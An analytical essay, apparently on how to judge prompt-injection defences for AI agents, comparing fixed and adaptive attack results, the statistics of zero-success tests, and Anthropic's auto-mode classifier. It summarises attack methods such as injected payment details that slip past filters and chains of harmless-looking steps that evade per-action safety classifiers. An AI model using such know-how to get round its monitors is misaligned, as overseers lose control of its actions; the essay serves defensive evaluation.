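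An attacker who cannot safely send dozens of emails to a company's assistant could practise elsewhere, though how well this works depends on the system they practise on. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested whether strings of tokens that had worked on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, also worked on larger models. The strings kept much of their effect on other Qwen models but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks in ordinary language may transfer better, since He and Zharmagambetov found strategies that worked across several model families and in 21 of their 41 scenarios. An attacker can also pay for access to the same commercial model the company uses, though it may not have the same defences around it.

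The objection about budgets is strongest for models that already resist most attacks. In the same study of automated attacks, a search that used GPT-5 to attack GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, although across four independent runs it found at least one success for 30% of the task pairs. When the smaller GPT-5 Mini attacked the same target, the success rate was 0.4%, so the more than tenfold difference came from the attacker. A defence that passed a test with last year's attacking model may do worse against this year's, even if the defence hasn't changed.

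### How much a real attacker can see

Ma and colleagues criticise Nasr and colleagues' study for giving attackers more information than they would usually have. Participants in its contest could watch the agent work, and the study's search received a filter's confidence scores. A stranger who emails an AI assistant usually cannot see its reasoning or those scores. Ma and colleagues add that the reported results partly depended on feedback from human experts, which other researchers cannot easily reproduce. In their view, the study shows which defences someone could break in principle, and a more practical test should assume attackers have fewer advantages.

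The benchmark *AutoDojo* gives the attacker only a count of successes. A thief who plants false payment details, for instance, can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed. The attacker does not know the agent's defence or the user's exact request. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier attacks, suggests why some did better, and writes a new one. The program then tests the new attack on several user requests and adds it to the list. It runs this cycle only six times for each of the attacker's goals.

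Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly vulnerable model. DataFilter uses a language model to remove injected instructions. The last four defences limit what the agent can do.

| Defence | Fixed attack | *AutoDojo* | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
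| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The three filters with low rates in the first column all did much worse against the adaptive attacks. In one example, PIGuard removed most of the fixed attack from a bill. But it let through a version that looked like ordinary payment details and contained no recognisable instruction, and the agent then paid the attacker.

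*AutoDojo* did worse than the fixed attack in several rows. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, for example, it succeeded 34.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the fixed attack. The fixed attack is a blunt command, which works well if nothing blocks it, while *AutoDojo*'s subtler texts are less effective as instructions. To measure what adaptation adds, Ma and colleagues also required the program to report a new attack, even if one of the existing attacks it started from had done better. A real attacker would use whichever text worked, so the attacker's true success rate is at least as high as the larger figure in each row. A lower figure for *AutoDojo* than for the fixed attack is therefore not evidence that a defence resists adaptive attacks.

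Attack success also depended on the type of request. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside document, such as a to-do list on a web page. It is hard to filter out attacks by looking for instructions when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the document. However, the 54.2% figure comes from only 24 attack cases based on four user requests.

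Ma and colleagues then varied the amount of feedback. When they gave the attacking model the reason each attempt had failed and PIGuard's scores, as Nasr and colleagues had done, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it wrote texts to get past the filter that no longer worked on the agent. Feedback on which individual requests an attack had succeeded with did help in one setting, raising the success rate on travel tasks from 8.6% to 15.7%.

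*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports a more regular relationship, in which the number of queries an attack needs is almost inversely proportional to the information each response reveals. Halving this information would make an attacker send about twice as many queries. Hiding a filter's scores is therefore worthwhile, but it only slows a persistent attacker.

Several of the low scores on fixed benchmarks rose sharply even against an attacker who saw almost nothing, so the objection about feedback is not a good defence of those scores. It is, however, a reason not to treat Nasr and colleagues' rates as forecasts. Against PIGuard, their search succeeded in 71% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas *AutoDojo* succeeded in 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models and cases differ, but the attackers also had different budgets and information. A company that expects only attackers with limited budgets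 and information could reasonably give more weight to the lower figure.

As Nasr and colleagues grant, such a company could also benefit from a filter that experts can beat. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 50.4% to zero. But it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 63.2% to 33.3%.

### Adaptation or more attempts?

Adaptive tests usually allow many attempts, while fixed tests often allow one, so some of the difference between their results could come from repetition alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) offers the clearest evidence of this. Its benchmark, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, has 21 scenarios in which a model must, for instance, keep a password secret or avoid approving something on the basis of a forged message. An attacking model gets up to 15 rounds and keeps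 a record of every earlier attempt and response, but the target starts afresh each time.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

| Target | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Repetition could account for much of the last row. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 rounds would be

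1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. An attacker with the same 15 attempts but no record of them succeeded in none. In these scenarios, at least, the attacker succeeded by learning from its failures, and extra attempts without that learning achieved nothing.

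The success rate was still rising after 15 rounds, so the 15-round figures are not upper limits. The average also doesn't describe each model's weaknesses well. In a larger follow-up with 60 contests per target, Opus revealed a password in 38 and never accepted a forged authorisation, while Gemini revealed the password in 12 and accepted the forgery in 47. A company whose assistant handles passwords would learn little from the overall ranking.

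Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks word for word. The attacks worked again 67.2% of the time on the same model, but only 11.8% of the time on a different one. Collections of old attacks can make a new system look strong partly because attackers fitted those attacks to other systems.

The experiments also tested two simple changes to the target. Letting the target remember the earlier rounds reduced attack success from 57.4% to 31.5%. Adding a paragraph that told the model to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it reduced attack success from 40.7% to 25.9% across six scenarios. In the two scenarios that relied on forged authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 in 45. These results suggest that a prompting defence can have some effect on an adaptive attacker with limited attempts, if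 the defence addresses the weakness the attacker is using.

The benchmark is a limited guide to deployed products because it tests models rather than separate safeguards, the models have no real tools, and the attacking models sometimes refuse to write attacks that a person would try.

### When the adaptive test uses different cases

Adaptive tests take a lot of resources, so researchers often run them on fewer cases than fixed tests. The choice of cases can then affect the comparison. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences on two small open models. They used 420 cases for the fixed attacks and 40 for six adaptive attacks, one of them from Geng and colleagues. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. The average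 success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, and it was 11.5 points higher for adaptive attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

However, He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because a fixed attack had already succeeded on them against the undefended model, so the increase reflects both adaptation and the selection of vulnerable cases. Comparing defences within the adaptive results avoids this problem, because every defence was tested on the same 40 cases. The following averages are for Qwen3-4B, and RETA is He and colleagues' own defence.

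| Defence | Fixed attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard had nearly the best score against fixed attacks, but against adaptive attacks it was no better than having no defence. MetaSecAlign more than halved the success rate of adaptive attacks. It did much worse in Nasr and colleagues' study, where the search succeeded against it in 96% of cases. The two studies used different models and budgets, and the table averages six attacks of varying strength, whereas a real attacker would use the strongest.

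He et al. also show why adding adaptive attacks to a model's training may not help. They trained Qwen3-4B on successful attacks from a single attacking model, which mostly produced variations on two templates. The trained model resisted similar attacks better, but the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore rewards the attacking model for producing varied attacks, and trains the agent to check that each action follows from the user's request.

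### Who ran the adaptive test

RETA's low scores were reported by its own designers, but they used six attacks, most of them from other researchers. Other designers rely on a single attack of their own. *MINE* (2026), for example, introduces a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents, and tests it against an attacker who knows the filter's algorithm and settings and places two malicious passages at opposite ends of a document. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on a set of longer ones.

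This is better evidence than a fixed benchmark would give, because the designers looked for a weakness specific to their filter. But the result covers only the weakness they thought of. The thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also survived their designers' adaptive tests. An outside team has more reason to keep looking and may look in different places.

Few defences in these studies did well when outsiders attacked them adaptively. CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted text, is the clearest example of one that did. *AutoDojo*'s highest success rate against it on any of the five models was 1.8%, the same as for the fixed attack on that model. The success rate against Progent, which limits the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, also changed little and was at most 7.7%. Rates against ROPE and DRIFT stayed below 10% too, but some of Ma's co-authors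 had helped to design those defences.

CaMeL's result came with worse performance on ordinary work, as the table for GPT-4o mini shows. *AutoDojo*'s attacker had six rounds and did not know the agent's policy, so a stronger test is possible. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because most of their attacks could not have succeeded against it, whatever their wording. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a harder test for defences that control an agent's actions. Its attacker knows the policy, tries to forge the labels that show where data came from, and tries to trick the user into approving a harmful action. The paper leaves open whether such defences would keep attack success near zero under those conditions.

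## What has been shown when no attack succeeds?

When every attack in a test fails, the developer can truthfully report an attack success rate of zero. How much this shows about the safeguard depends on which attacks the testers tried and whether those attacks would have failed without it. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a well-documented case.

Claude Code runs commands on the user's computer and, in its older default setting, regularly stops to ask for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, which suggests that many click without reading. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's tool calls in place of the user and is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in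 a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A separate probe scans web pages, files and other tool results for injected instructions, and adds a warning if it finds any.

When the agent runs on Opus 5, the classifier is Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) explains that the classifier sees the tool calls but not their results, because the results could contain an attack on the classifier.

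### The test of auto mode

Anthropic commissioned a prompt-injection test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, before making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each one ten times on each model. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or stealing money. Trajectory Labs also ran the same scenarios on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has a similar feature called Auto-review.

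| Agent | Attack success with no approval checks | Attack success with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Without auto mode, the Claude models already resisted nearly every attack, so the first row shows a floor effect. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, an auto mode that did nothing would still have had about a 51% chance of showing no successful attacks in 720 attempts on a given model. The test is better evidence about OpenAI's feature, which stopped roughly 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

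Anthropic also discloses that Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model absent from the results. Anthropic presents this as a strength because every model in the test faced attacks that were new to it. But it means nobody revised an attack after it failed against the newer models or auto mode. Attacks fitted to one model often fail on another, as Jain and colleagues found when they replayed theirs.

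The zero success rate is still good news about the models. Attacks that succeeded against a leading competitor almost one time in five hardly ever worked on them, even with no approval checks. But this means the result is mostly due to whatever made the models resistant, and a customer deciding whether to rely on auto mode needs to know what auto mode adds.

A smaller test provides better evidence on that question. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from the Opus 5 system card, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model. Attacks on agents that use a web browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without auto mode's protections. With them, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. At a rate of 3.7%, one try at each scenario would produce about five successes on average, and the chance of none would be under 1%, so auto mode probably stopped some attacks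 in that test.

### How much zero successes can rule out

Suppose that each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make this chance exactly 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

When none of 720 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.42%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

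The 720 attempts were not independent, however, because they were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If an attack fails once because the model detects it, it will probably fail the other nine times for the same reason. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the test contains only 72 observations and the upper bound is about 4.1%. The right figure lies between that and the bound for 720 independent attempts. Writing more scenarios would lower the 4.1% figure, but running the existing ones a hundred times each would not.

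Both bounds also assume that future attacks come from the same source as the tested ones, written by the same people with the same methods against the same older model. So neither bound limits the success rate of an attack designed specifically to beat auto mode.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

Even a low success rate can matter if someone can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which gives the following values for the rates above.

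| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (average without auto mode) | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.42% (upper bound, 720 independent attempts) | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| 4.1% (upper bound, 72 observations) | 34% | 98% | Almost 100% |

The last two rows are worst cases, and the true success rate of these attacks with auto mode on could be far lower, or zero. But even on the more favourable assumption, the test alone cannot rule out a one-in-three chance that at least one of 100 such attacks would succeed.

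Measured success rates usually rise more slowly over repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. This is probably because the chance of success varies between targets. If some targets fail within a few attempts and others never do, the average success rate levels off.

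An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, as attackers with a record of their earlier attempts did in Jain and colleagues' smaller experiment. The formula is therefore a rough guide that can overestimate or underestimate success, so developers need to measure success at several numbers of attempts.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a system through a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result alone would have given a very different picture of how well the model resists attacks.

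Later models did much better. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, records further progress on prompt injection. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is more useful than the 0 of 720 because it is tied to a number of attempts and leaves some room to compare models. It still doesn't show how often attackers would succeed with 100 or 1,000 attempts.

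A product can also limit how often an attacker can try. Auto mode does this within a session by returning to manual approval after three consecutive blocks. This does not stop an attacker from trying again in another session or with another user, and it does not help against an attack that never triggers a block.

### A targeted attack on the same product

On 26 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its results, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described such an attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), written under the name wunderwuzzi. He says he wanted to see how Anthropic's result of zero would hold up against an attack aimed at auto mode. His attack combined steps that each looked harmless and ended with Claude Code running his code on the user's machine.

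In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley tested three variants five times each. He reports three successes each for two of the variants and four for the other. With so few runs, the success rates are very uncertain.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 10 of 15, all variants together | 67% | 38% to 88% |

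The last row treats the variants as equally effective, which they may not be. The widely repeated figure of "up to 80%" is the best result from three very small samples, and a tester who runs several variants and quotes the best one will tend to overstate its success rate. Rehberger stresses that the sample is small. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes him calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

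Fifteen runs are nevertheless enough to show that the attack works. If its true success rate were 0.42%, the upper bound from 720 independent attempts, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million. If the rate were 4.1%, the chance would be about one in 1,600. So bad luck can't explain the difference between the two tests.

In a few runs, Claude detected the attack and tried to shut down the malicious program, but auto mode blocked it. Willison (2026) draws attention to this failure in a post also called *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. A classifier designed to flag drastic actions can misclassify cleaning up after an attack as doing damage. Counting blocked attacks would not reveal this failure, because it happened after the attack had succeeded.

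Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic. By his account, relayed by The Next Web, the company replied that auto mode was working as designed and described it as a convenience that relies on a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security. Crosley adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", taking the position that users should rely on operating-system isolation and limits on network access to contain an agent, and that a classifier cannot be expected to catch a determined attack built from harmless-looking steps. These are paraphrases, and Anthropic had not commented publicly on the finding when The Next Web's article appeared.

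The reply is consistent with Anthropic's original post, which states that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But the post also has a section headed "Auto mode reduces prompt injection risk", with the zero as its main evidence. Rehberger thought Anthropic was sending mixed messages by advertising that result and then treating his attack as outside the feature's scope. Crosley considers the reply honest but thinks Anthropic should not have marketed the zero as a property of the product.

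Like Rehberger, AI Now Institute got past auto mode. Its *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on agents that developers ask to check outside software for security flaws. The attack worked with several models, including Sonnet 5, one of the three models with a perfect record in Trajectory Labs' test.

### Why both results can be true

Trajectory Labs estimated the average success rate of a collection of attacks that its testers had built for another model, while Rehberger measured the success of one attack that he had built for this product. The average can be close to zero even when one attack works most of the time, if the collection contains nothing like that attack. Real attackers keep using an attack once they find one that works, rather than choosing at random from a collection.

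The attack may not belong to the category that Trajectory Labs tested. Willison later endorsed a reader's argument that it is not a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows an instruction from the attacker. Instead, the attacker arranges the agent's surroundings so that the agent's own sensible decisions cause the harm. If the argument is right, a probe that looks for injected instructions would have nothing to detect, and a perfect score on 72 prompt-injection scenarios would not apply to this attack.

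Crosley explains the classifier's failure in a similar way. The classifier checks whether each action is dangerous and whether it fits the user's request. Every action in Rehberger's attack passed that check, but the actions were dangerous in combination. Microsoft's toolkit has the same limitation, as its developers acknowledge, and so would any safeguard that checks actions one at a time.

This also affects how the layers of a defence combine. The Decoder writes that an attacker has to beat auto mode's two layers independently. If a model falls for 0.09% of attacks, and a classifier misses 7% of the harmful actions that follow, multiplying the two gives

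0.0009 × 0.07 ≈ 0.00006

or about one success in 16,000 attempts. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. In Rehberger's attack, the model and the classifier both approved the steps because the steps looked harmless, so getting past one layer also meant getting past the other.

Both results also come from tests of particular software versions. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code. In early September, according to Crosley, version 2.1.257 stopped approving several kinds of action automatically and began asking before the agent first read files outside its working folders. Anthropic does not state in its release notes whether these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published its comparison.

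### What the other evidence for auto mode tests

Anthropic's post contains three further kinds of evidence, which concern different claims from the prompt-injection test.

| Evidence | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study with 1,053 paid testers | Whether the classifier recognises dangerous commands better than people do | Auto mode caught 89%, people 13.6% |
| Apollo Research's attacks | Whether the classifier stops harmful actions that testers design to expose its weaknesses | Miss rate fell from 12% to 7% |
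| Flagged customer sessions | Whether less harm happens in ordinary use | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manual ones |

In the study with paid testers, participants did coding work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 participants refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Participants refused about 17% of the commands early in the session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

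Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a participant had approved, and participants refused only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. That is a strong argument for replacing routine approval requests, though people may be more careful with their own code than in a test environment where they have nothing to lose. Anthropic does not say how many different commands were tested. If there were only a few, auto mode's 89% block rate is less certain than 1,053 trials would suggest, for the same reason that 72 scenarios repeated ten times are not 720 independent trials.

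The study includes no attacker who chooses commands to get past the classifier. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result, and does not see how any version of auto mode could stop malicious software packages.

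The work by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, comes closer to an adaptive test. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and passed the successful ones to Anthropic with recommendations. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the original version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The fall from 12% to 7% covers both the shared and the unseen attacks.

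The retest is good evidence that Anthropic did more than memorise the attacks it had been shown, but it does not show how the classifier would do against attackers who studied the improved version and started again. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot's goal as developing methods for testing monitors, and reports no miss rates of its own. Apollo combined inserted failures with a fixed benchmark and a more dynamic kind of attack. Its attacks begin when the agent is already about to do something harmful, so the 7% miss rate describes the classifier alone. Anthropic also warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic.

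The customer sessions are the only evidence about harm in use. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm means damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Auto mode did better at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, but users chose their own settings and may have used auto mode for different work. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the difference among all sessions could be larger or smaller if the safety systems flag a larger share of sessions in one mode than in the other.

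An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a weakness that none of these tests would reveal. It tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the user's permission were not. It cites the 17% miss rate that Anthropic had reported for real traffic and finds a significantly higher rate on its own tasks, largely because the classifier did not check file edits. Better detection alone cannot close this gap in action coverage.

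The classifier's miss rate in these tests was 7%, 11%, 17% and, in one case, higher still. The tests covered different versions, and each group of testers chose different actions, so no single figure is the true miss rate. The zero from Trajectory Labs measures the model and its safeguards together, on attacks that the model mostly resisted without their help, so it does not show a lower miss rate for the classifier.

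### Why a failed search is weak evidence

A null result supports a defence only if the testers would probably have succeeded against a weak one. Suppose a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong product would survive any test. If the testers would break a weak product 90% of the time, it has a 10% chance of surviving. After a null result, the probability that the product is strong is

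0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

or about 91%. If the testers would break a weak product only 20% of the time, the same null result raises the probability from 50% to only about 56%. The report from either test would contain the same zero.

Automated attackers are especially likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Many learn by trial and error, favouring changes that raise their score. If every attempt scores zero, the attacker cannot distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, so it has nothing to learn from. A strong defence can cause this, but so can a poor starting point, a badly chosen scoring method or a search that ends too soon.

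*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in a test of its own defence. The defence trains a model to ignore injected text by having it imitate its own responses to the same documents without the injection. On *AgentDojo*, it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on Google's Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only one percentage point.

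Dhouib and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack with PISmith, a published program that revises its injections according to how the target responds. For most combinations of model and defence, its score stayed at zero, so it had no successful injection to build on. They write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leave these runs out of their results. They limit their claims to fixed attacks and describe resistance to adaptive attacks as an open question.

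The other results support this caution. Spotlighting, one of the defences compared with RAISED, let through 43.9% of *AgentDojo*'s fixed attacks on Gemma. If an adaptive program scored zero against a defence that weak, the program would be at fault, and its zero against a stronger defence would be very little evidence that the defence worked.

When a paper leaves out the runs, readers learn less about what the researchers tried. A fuller report could describe the failed search, its budget and its results on weaker defences, without counting it as evidence of robustness. Dhouib and colleagues did part of this by naming the program and explaining how it failed. To get a useful answer, they would have had to modify the program, for instance so that it gave credit for partial progress.

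### What makes a null result informative

Five conditions determine how likely a test is to break a weak defence, and therefore how strongly a null result suggests that the defence works. The last column applies them to Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode.

| Condition | What testers should have | Trajectory Labs' test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A description of the defence, and attacks designed to beat it | Attacks optimised against an older model |
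| Budget | Enough attempts for the success rate to level off | Ten repeats of each finished attack |
| Feedback | Responses from the defended system, which they use to revise attacks | None from the models in the results |
| Skill | A record of breaking similar systems | An outside specialist company |
| Positive control | Proof that the same method breaks a comparable system | 19.03% success against Codex with no approval checks |

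The positive control is often the easiest condition to meet, because testers can use the attacks they already have. They can run the same search against the system with its safeguard switched off, or against an older defence that others have broken. If the search fails there too, the null result is weak evidence about the safeguard. Trajectory Labs' attacks worked on Codex, which partly meets this condition, but they barely worked on the same Claude models without auto mode, which is the comparison that matters most for assessing auto mode.

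A control can also be too easy, because breaking an undefended chatbot does not show that testers could find a subtle flaw in a layered defence. The control should resemble the system under test and have a known weakness of the kind testers are looking for.

Budget means the number of times testers could revise an attack, not the number of attempts they counted. Repeating a finished attack ten times measures how reliable it is, while ten rounds of revision might turn it into one that works. The most useful report gives the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 rounds, along with the time and money spent, so that readers can see whether the rate was still rising when the testers stopped. When no attack succeeds, there is no such curve to show, but testers can publish the one for the comparison system. If most successes against that system came after round 50, a search that stopped at round 20 was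 too short.

A null result is stronger when the testers had more knowledge and feedback than a real attacker would have, because a defence that survives well-informed testers should also survive less informed ones. If those testers do find an attack, their advantages make the result harder to apply to real attackers, as Ma and colleagues argued about the study by Nasr and colleagues. Extra feedback can also mislead an attacker, as it did in Ma and colleagues' test of PIGuard, so testers with full access should include the simpler attacks available to an outsider.

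Testers' skill is the hardest condition to quantify, and job titles are a poor guide to it. Willison calls Rehberger one of the most credible prompt injection researchers, based on Rehberger's years of finding flaws in real products. A company that commissions a test could report its testers' record against similar systems and pay them more for a successful attack than for finding no flaws.

In a better test of auto mode, several outside teams would get the current version and revise their attacks against it for a fixed period. They would run every attack with auto mode on and off, and also try their methods on an earlier version with a known flaw. If the teams broke the earlier version and often succeeded with auto mode off, but never broke the current version, that would be strong evidence that the current version protects against attackers with similar resources. The test would also have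 to allow attacks like Rehberger's, in which no single step looks wrong.

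## How can passing test suites mislead buyers?

Few buyers see the details that determine how much a test result is worth. They usually see a salesperson's summary of another summary, and each version can be true while suggesting more than the one before. For example, if a vendor's filter blocks a well-known injection phrase in a test, a salesperson could truthfully write that the filter passed an injection test, and buyers may assume that it blocks other injections too.

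| Writer | Statement | What readers may take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | "Test 212 passed: known injection string blocked" | The filter recognises this string |
| Product manager | "Goal hijacking: covered", in a table of the ten OWASP risks | The filter stops goal hijacking |
| Marketing team | "Covers all ten OWASP agentic risks" | The product protects agents from the main risks |
| Salesperson, answering a buyer's security questionnaire | "Protection against prompt injection: yes, see our OWASP table" | Someone has checked that the protection works |

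Nobody in this example has to lie, because the product manager needs a feature for each row and a filter is a reasonable one to list beside goal hijacking. The questionnaire can make the last step easy. One from the vendor GLACIS (2026) puts prompt injection, jailbreaking, output filtering and adversarial robustness in a single category and maps it to OWASP and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A vendor's own OWASP table looks like a complete answer to a questionnaire arranged this way.

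### What "covered" means in a vendor's table

Microsoft marked a risk "Covered" if its toolkit had a feature that addressed it, but other companies use the word differently. Aguardic, which sells policy controls for agents, marks the prevention of unauthorised actions "Covered", although the customer has to write the list of allowed actions. It marks third-party attack testing "Not Covered", so careful readers can see that the product comes without that evidence.

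*Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* advertises an open-source testing tool with 209 tests and reports that it has 100% coverage of the security part of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Coverage means that the tool has tests for a requirement, whether or not any agent has passed them. The page lists four requirements for the 100% figure, while the security part of the standard's July 2026 release has ten. The figure may include only requirements that a testing tool can check. The page also warns readers that "your procurement team is going to ask about this."

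A test by the vendor Prediction Guard shows how much a row of ticks can hide. Shirodkar, Nain and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming Agentic AI*, describe how Purdue University students built ten deliberately vulnerable agents, one for each OWASP risk. The students attacked every agent with Prediction Guard's product off and then on. The product had a safeguard for each risk, so the company could truthfully have said that it covered all ten. For four of the risks, the only safeguard was the same injection filter:

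| Risk | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Insecure messages between agents | 100% |
| Abuse of identity or privileges | 75% |
| Tampering with components | 75% |
| Poisoned memory | 33% |

The 33% figure represents one attack out of three. With so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%, so the test cannot establish how well the filter handles poisoned memory. Unlike a tick, however, the figure does show that the filter can miss such attacks.

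Across all ten risks, the attack success rate fell from 81% to 23%, a reduction of 72%. Shirodkar and colleagues report that the product blocked "77% of the attacks that succeeded against the unprotected agents". They seem to have subtracted 23% from 100%, which wrongly counts attacks that failed without the product as attacks it blocked. The students also used a prepared set of attacks, not adaptive ones. Even so, Prediction Guard published an undefended baseline and its two worst results, which is more than most vendors publish.

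### Why buyers seldom discover the difference

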